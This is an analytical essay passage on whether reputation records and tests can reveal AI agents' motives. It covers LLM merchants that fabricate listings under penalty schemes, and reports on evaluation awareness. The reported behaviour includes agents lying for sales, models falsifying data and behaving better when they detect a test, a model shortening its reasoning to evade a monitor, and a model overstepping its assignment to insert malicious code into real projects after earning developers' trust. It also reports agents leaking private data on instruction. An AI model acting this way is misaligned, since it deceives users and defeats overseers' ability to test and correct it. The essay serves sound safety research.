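Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other ways of turning complaints into reputations in simulated markets with 30 merchants. They scored each by how many buyers were misled and how many sales honest sellers lost, and CARP had the best total for all four models. Honest sellers kept all of their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty, 96% under the beta formula and 89% under a version of CARP without forgiven complaints.

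CARP protects buyers partly by steering them away from merchants with low reputations. Those merchants sell less, so they mislead fewer people even if they keep lying.

To get the merchants to stop lying, Yang and colleagues added SPARC, a short note that appears in a merchant's prompt after a round in which its reputation fell. The note says that reputation and sales have fallen and that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you". It then tells the merchant to reverse that change, without mentioning honesty. They tested it by comparing four groups:

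| Does lying lower the merchant's reputation? | Note in the prompt | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Neutral note about organisation and wording | Almost none |
| Yes | Neutral note about organisation and wording | Almost none |
| Yes | SPARC | Large fall |

The neutral notes appeared in the same rounds as SPARC's. In the version that kept SPARC's reminder in the prompt after the first fall, fabrication was about 60 percentage points lower for Gemma and Llama than in the group that could lie freely and got the neutral note. It was 17 and 34 points lower for the other two models.

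Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants lie when there is no penalty and hold back out of self-interest when lying reduces their sales. This is doubtful because merchants in the third group could see their reputation and sales fall, yet fabricated about as much as merchants who lost nothing. Fabrication fell only when merchants also received a note instructing them to undo their last change.

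No group received SPARC's note without a real penalty, so the merchants may only have been following a well-timed instruction. A further experiment could lower a merchant's reputation at random after it had added a true feature, and then send the note. If the merchant withdrew the true feature as readily as a false one, it would be learning to reverse changes rather than to be honest.

SPARC also depends on the seller's cooperation. A marketplace can send a warning to a seller's AI agent, but the seller could filter out the warning or tell the agent to ignore it.

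### Lies that draw no complaints

CARP can work without the platform knowing the truth, as long as enough customers notice when they have been misled. Yang and colleagues mention claims such as "organic" and "clinically tested", which a buyer may be unable to check even after using the product. Suppose 5% of satisfied customers complain and only 7% of misled ones do. A seller whose every claim is false then has a complaint rate of 7%, so if τ is 7.5%, it is not penalized. A warrant has the same weakness, because nobody will challenge a claim that seems true. For claims like these, a marketplace needs laboratory tests or inspections, at least of a random sample.

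A calculating seller can also keep its lies just below the limit. Yang and colleagues estimate that the best strategy of this kind would mislead about 2% of buyers under their normal assumptions, and 12.5% if satisfied customers complained four times as often. AI merchants told to try this misjudged the limit and fabricated 47–77% of the features they added. They lost much of their reputation but still misled 24–35% of buyers, more than either estimate for the best strategy.

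### Complaints that are lies

Yang and colleagues simulated false complaints as random mistakes, but a rival can also file them deliberately against a chosen seller. Suppose an honest seller with 4.5 stars has 100 customers in a round, five of whom complain by mistake. A rival buys ten products under false names and complains about all of them. The complaint rate rises to 15 in 110, or 13.6%, and with c at 0.5 the seller loses about two thirds of a star. The same attack would take only about a quarter of a star from a one-star seller, so CARP makes the most trusted sellers the most attractive targets.

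The platform could count only complaints from paying customers, but an attacker who gets a refund can complain almost for free. It could also fine people for false complaints, as warrants do with the $1 fee, but then it would have to find out who was lying, which CARP was meant to avoid.

### Honest newcomers

Even without an attacker, chance complaints hurt small sellers most. If 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, an honest seller with ten sales has a 40% chance of at least one complaint, which means a complaint rate of at least 10%, above the forgiven 7.5%. With 100 sales, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is close to zero. Honest sellers lost no sales in the simulations, which suggests their complaint rates rarely exceeded the limit.

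A platform could protect newcomers by forgiving more complaints until they have made, say, 50 sales. But a cheat could lie for 50 sales and come back under a new name. Requiring warrants from newcomers would prevent this, but only for those who can afford the stake. If TruthMarketTwin's sellers had to pay the stake out of their $18 budget, each warranted good product would tie up $12. A seller could offer only one and earn $4, whereas nine cheap products described honestly would earn $9.

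### Sellers who don't mind the stake

A warrant can deter even a billionaire from lying if the billionaire only wants the money from the sale, since losing $8 to gain $6 is a bad deal at any level of wealth. It can fail when a seller gains something outside the sale. A large company might accept the loss on thousands of false warrants if doing so drove an honest competitor out of business. The stake would have to exceed that gain, which the platform can't see, and a stake that large would shut out most honest sellers.

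The thesis *Truth warrants* reports three large studies in which social media users could stake money on the truth of what they posted. These warrants improved the quality of the news they shared. But someone who spreads a false story to win an election may accept losing the stake as a campaign expense.

Under CARP, a reputation can't fall below zero, so a seller with no stars left has no more reputation to lose by lying.

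### Changed explanations

In both experiments, the agents explained their decisions in writing, and their explanations changed when the penalties did. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers in the ratings-only market wrote mostly about repairing trust after bad reviews, and some about risky short-term strategies. With warrants, sellers wrote more about product quality and truthful marketing. Lei and colleagues conclude that enforcement changed the agents' reasoning "at the cognitive level".

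There are simpler explanations. The prompt in the market with warrants described penalties for misleading claims, so we would expect sellers to mention them. Sellers who had cheated less also had less trust to repair. A wholly selfish seller would also write about truthful marketing if it thought honesty was now more profitable.

Yang and colleagues had a language model label merchants' explanations for their decisions. With SPARC, the model labeled 62–80% of the explanations "self-correction", meaning that merchants blamed a fall in reputation or sales on a claim they had added and decided to drop that claim. Merchants who could lie freely almost never gave such explanations, but they also had no fall in reputation to explain.

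Another group of merchants had a prompt stating in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. When lying was penalised, these merchants gave self-correcting explanations for 27–69% of their decisions, yet they went on fabricating about half of the features they added, compared with 6–31% for the merchants with SPARC. So an agent can write that it is correcting its false claims while it continues to make them.

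The merchants' behaviour after the penalty had passed is better evidence of their motives. In one version of SPARC, the reminder in a merchant's prompt disappeared once its reputation stopped falling, and the merchants then started fabricating again. They stayed honest in the version that kept the reminder in the prompt permanently.

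## Can a record of good conduct show what an agent wants?

A good act is evidence of concern for others only if an agent without that concern would probably have acted differently. The accurate listings that the AI merchants wrote under SPARC's reminder don't meet this condition.

### When nobody seems to be looking

Suppose a customer accidentally pays a seller £50 too much and doesn't seem to notice. Say 90% of caring sellers return the money, and 10% of uncaring ones do so out of caution. Assume also that in ordinary sales, which customers rate, caring sellers behave well 99% of the time and uncaring ones 95%.

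The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the seller cares, divided by its probability if the seller doesn't. For a good sale it is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and for the returned £50 it is 0.90/0.10, or 9. Each observation multiplies the odds that the seller cares by its ratio, so returning the £50 raises the odds as much as about 53 good sales in a row. Keeping the money would divide the odds by 9.

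How much a seller's conduct shows about their motives depends on whether they think they are being watched. A seller who suspects a test will return the money whatever their motives, but one who has forgotten about the camera over the till will act as if alone.

An observer can also look at how an agent treats people who can't reward it. An employer might ask the receptionist how an applicant behaved while waiting, but this stops working once applicants learn about it and are all polite to receptionists. The way an agent helps can be informative too. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* found in five experiments that helping without first weighing the cost makes a person seem more trustworthy. But earlier researchers had found that people are more likely to help this way when someone is watching, so a calculating person can do it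 for show.

A reputation system can compare reports from observers who don't know each other. Someone who only pretends to care about others has reason to charm a manager but not a temporary cleaner, so the reports from those two should differ more than they would for someone who cares about both. Reports can also differ for innocent reasons, as with a nurse who is gentle with patients and short with salesmen.

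Observations like these can become a measurement if the cost of giving is raised until the agent stops. In the donation game, a donor makes a gift worth 3 to the recipient as long as its cost is below 3w + r, where w is the weight the donor puts on the recipient's payoff and r is the value of a good name to the donor. Suppose Ann gives in public until the cost reaches 2.4, but in private only until it reaches 0.6. Reputation can't affect her private choices, so 3w is 0.6 and w is 0.2. The remaining 1.8 is r, the value of a good name to her.

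A large private gift is a costly signal that is hard to fake, because it is worthwhile only for someone who gains from seeing the recipient do well. *Cooperating to show that you care* compares this to chicks begging for food. A hungry chick gains more from food than a fed one, so begging may be worth the effort only for the hungry chick.

A public sacrifice may only show patience. In the model from *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, patient people are more likely both to contribute to a joint project and to repay trust later, so others can sensibly choose partners by their contributions, even if those contributions benefit nobody. But a patient agent with no concern for others would also be chosen this way.

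### Eleven wrong accusations in twelve

Suppose a marketplace secretly tests its 10,000 sellers by overpaying each of them, and 100 of the sellers follow a psychopathic strategy. Of those 100, 90 keep the money. So do 990 (10%) of the other 9,900, perhaps because they didn't notice or were short of money that week. Only one in twelve of the sellers who fail the test therefore follows a psychopathic strategy. The table shows what happens if the marketplace repeats the test with those who failed.

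| Tests failed in a row | Uncaring sellers | Other sellers | Share who are uncaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 73 | 10 | 88% |

The last two rows hold only if each failure is independent of the one before, but a caring seller whose accounting software hides overpayments will fail all three tests.

The same test is much better at clearing people. Only 10 of the 8,920 sellers who return the first overpayment are uncaring, so passing lowers the probability that a seller is uncaring from 1% to about 0.1%. The test would also be more useful where uncaring agents are common. If one seller in five were uncaring, 69% of those who failed once would be uncaring.

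The marketplace's response to a failure should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Banning every seller who fails once makes sense only if keeping an uncaring seller does more than 11 times as much harm as banning an honest one. Holding payments until the goods arrive harms an honest seller much less than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it.

Testing sellers' honesty by tempting them also causes some of the dishonesty that is detected. A seller who would never look for a chance to steal might keep £50 sent as a test if it arrives in a bad week. Large temptations are the most informative, but they are also the most likely to ruin someone who would otherwise never have faced one.

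The marketplace learns less from a passed test once sellers know about the tests. Suppose one overpayment in twenty is a test, and a seller who fails loses an account worth £20,000. Keeping an overpayment then costs the seller £1,000 on average, so even a seller who doesn't care about others will return any smaller overpayment. Returning £50 is therefore no longer evidence of concern for others.

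Testing people who think they are alone also means watching them without their knowledge. To find 100 uncaring sellers, this marketplace has to secretly watch 9,900 others. Comparing reports from unconnected observers links parts of people's lives that they may have good reasons to keep apart.

A caring seller who fails needs a way to recover. In principle, 53 good sales would restore their earlier standing, but a banned seller can't make any. They could explain that they hadn't noticed the money, but a cheat would say the same. Audiences in the model of rigid moral rules face this problem too. When they are unsure of someone's loyalty, they may demand that the person show it through a sacrifice, even if the person claims a legitimate excuse. A marketplace could let old failures fade, as Cairn does, or allow small sales under supervision, though some cheats would also return this way.

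### Agents that look for their own kind

People seldom set traps for each other. They mostly infer someone's values from whatever they happen to see, and Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that does this. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" chooses the action that maximises

own payoff + Σ (belief that player j is also a Bayesian Reciprocator) × (j's payoff).

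In the donation game's notation, w now equals the probability the agent assigns to the other player sharing its values, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the other player act. At first, it assigns a 50% chance to a stranger being a reciprocator. In the basic simulations, it splits the other 50% equally between selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's payoff as much as their own.

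Suppose Bob is a reciprocator and can give Alice 3 at a cost of 1. With w at 0.5, the gift is worth 1.5 to him, so he gives. Suppose also that players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. A selfish player is then 19 times as likely to refuse to help as either of the other types. If Alice then refuses to help Bob, his belief that she is a reciprocator falls from 50% to 9%, which is below one third, so he stops giving. If she had helped him once before refusing, the two acts would have cancelled out and he would have kept giving.

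Bob also takes into account what Alice knew. If he had earlier refused to help her, her refusal might be a reciprocator's response to someone who seemed selfish, but if she helped him anyway, he would conclude that she was probably an altruist. Each player makes these inferences by assuming that the others saw the same events.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agents in games whose costs, benefits and options kept changing, so players saw each other face both small and large temptations. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair played at least three games, or when pairs met only once but enough of their acts were public. Reciprocators coped well with clumsy actions, but selfish players took over when players misread 7.5% or more of what they saw. Private disagreements undermined stern judging in a similar way.

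The agents reward similarity rather than kindness. A reciprocator that became certain Alice was an altruist would give her payoff no weight and stop making sacrifices for her. This probably helps reciprocators survive, because it stops unconditional helpers from multiplying.

### What a patient imitator would do

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that a reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it", but none of the reciprocators' competitors in their simulations earns trust in order to exploit it later. The selfish players choose whatever gives them the highest payoff in the current game, so they reveal their selfishness the first time helping would lower their payoff.

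Suppose Alice is such an imitator. Bob doesn't know that this type exists, so he will mistake her for a reciprocator or an altruist. After she has helped him ten times, he will attribute her first refusals to accident, and by the same calculation as before, it takes eleven refusals to make him stop giving. If she has also refused to help known cheats, he will be almost certain that she is a reciprocator, and will give up nearly 3 so that she gains 3.

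Bob would do better if he allowed for imitators. Suppose he thinks they are half as common as reciprocators. However often Alice helps him or refuses to help a cheat, he can't be more than two-thirds sure that she is a reciprocator. He will then give up at most 2 for her to gain 3. He can still exchange small favours with her, but he won't do her the largest ones, which an imitator may be waiting for.

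The claim that nobody can fake the signal holds for an imitator who never stops, because an agent that acted like a reciprocator in every situation, seen or unseen, would be as good to deal with as a real one. But Bob sees only some situations, and Alice may know which ones, so she could act like a reciprocator only in those.

### Models that recognise a test

AI developers can offer a model the same temptation thousands of times, and the model need not remember any earlier attempt. No employer could test a bookkeeper this way. But the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

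Suppose a caring model resists a temptation planted as a test 90% of the time. An uncaring model resists 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and 90% of the time when it does. If the uncaring model never recognises tests, a caring model is 9 times as likely to pass one. If it recognises half of them, it passes 50% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.8. Four passes would raise the combined ratio to about 10 if recognising one test were independent of recognising another. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so repeated passes add less evidence than this.

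A rate of one half is realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

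Recognising a test seems to change at least one model's behaviour a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports a broader study of ten mostly older models. When told that someone might be monitoring them, they followed a rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

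However, a model that recognises a test may also behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models' conduct in a test with similar cases from real use. The test measured whether models respected warnings, and all six did so less often than in real use, by 10 to 37 points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones.

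Testers therefore can't assume that a model's real conduct is worse than its test results. The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with Astra in simulated hacking challenges. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects outside its assignment. Its methods included inventing identities and making useful contributions to earn developers' trust before submitting malicious code, as a patient imitator would. But Astra often considered that the projects might not be real, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their assignments, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated offers little reassurance.

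One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and let each model produce the next step. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. Astra still had fewer flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness. This is better evidence than tests with planted temptations provide, but it can't rule out awareness that the models didn't write down, and it covers only the temptations that arose in those tasks.

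OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, adversarial audits and monitoring of real use. Transluce, an outside research organisation, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation.

### Whose record is it?

A human seller stays roughly the same person from one sale to the next. An AI agent's record might describe the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the prompt, one running copy or the company that built the agent, and each of these can change separately.

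The prompt alone can make a large difference to an agent's conduct. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, in 18.8% of cases. When the prompt included a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. A customer who relied on the second figure would be misled if the agent's owner had deleted the policy. Safeguards outside the model cause the same problem. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Good conduct by Fable might be due to those safeguards, so it would be weaker evidence about Mythos.

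A record may also no longer apply after an update. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted differently to the same line in peralice's test, so a customer who had learned how to test one version would have been wrong about the next. A permanent number in a registry doesn't help if the owner can replace the model behind it. A more useful record would name the exact model version, prompt and tools, and keep only part of the old evidence when any of them changed.

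A developer outlasts any version of its model and has future sales to lose, so incentives probably work better on it than on the model. But the developer's record is a rough guide to a new product. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty from recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Copies of a model make evidence easier to collect, because what testers learn about one copy applies to the others. Copies also make mistakes more dangerous, because they can all fail at once. If 1,000 employees each have an independent 1% chance of stealing when tempted, about ten will probably steal. If 1,000 copies of one model have the same 1% chance but all react alike, there is a 99% chance that none steals and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is the same, but a company that could survive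 ten thefts might not survive a thousand.

Copies of the same model behave somewhat differently because of prompts and chance, but they can share a weakness. On a simulated message board that encouraged agents to leak private information or approve illicit access, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. A message that works on one copy of Sol has a good chance of working on another.

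Rare failures also matter more when many copies of a model are running. If a model passes 20,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.015% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 150 failures a day, even if the tests perfectly resembled the real tasks.

### Evidence from inside the model

Nobody can directly observe why a seller returned £50. But researchers can read an AI model's written reasoning and examine the activity of its network, which may help them tell whether two models with the same record have different motives.

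Written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote. In one test, Astra shortened its reasoning when told about a monitor, which sometimes let it avoid detection. Counts of how often a model mentions being tested may therefore be too low.

A model's internal activity can reveal some of what its text leaves out. Anthropic reports that in Claude Sonnet 5 it largely distinguishes tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report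 whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

When Claude Mythos 5 took reckless actions for a user, Anthropic found internal signs that it registered them as transgressive at the time. This makes an innocent mistake less likely but doesn't establish a motive. A model that disregarded other people and one that was too eager to finish its task could both take actions they recognised as transgressive.

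Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that the concept caused the action. Researchers can test this by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but the alteration may disturb other things as well. They also have no collection of naturally uncaring models to test their methods on. They can train models to have hidden goals, but these may be easier to find than goals that nobody planted. And if a developer keeps training a model until the internal signs look good, the training may change the signs without changing what the model would do.
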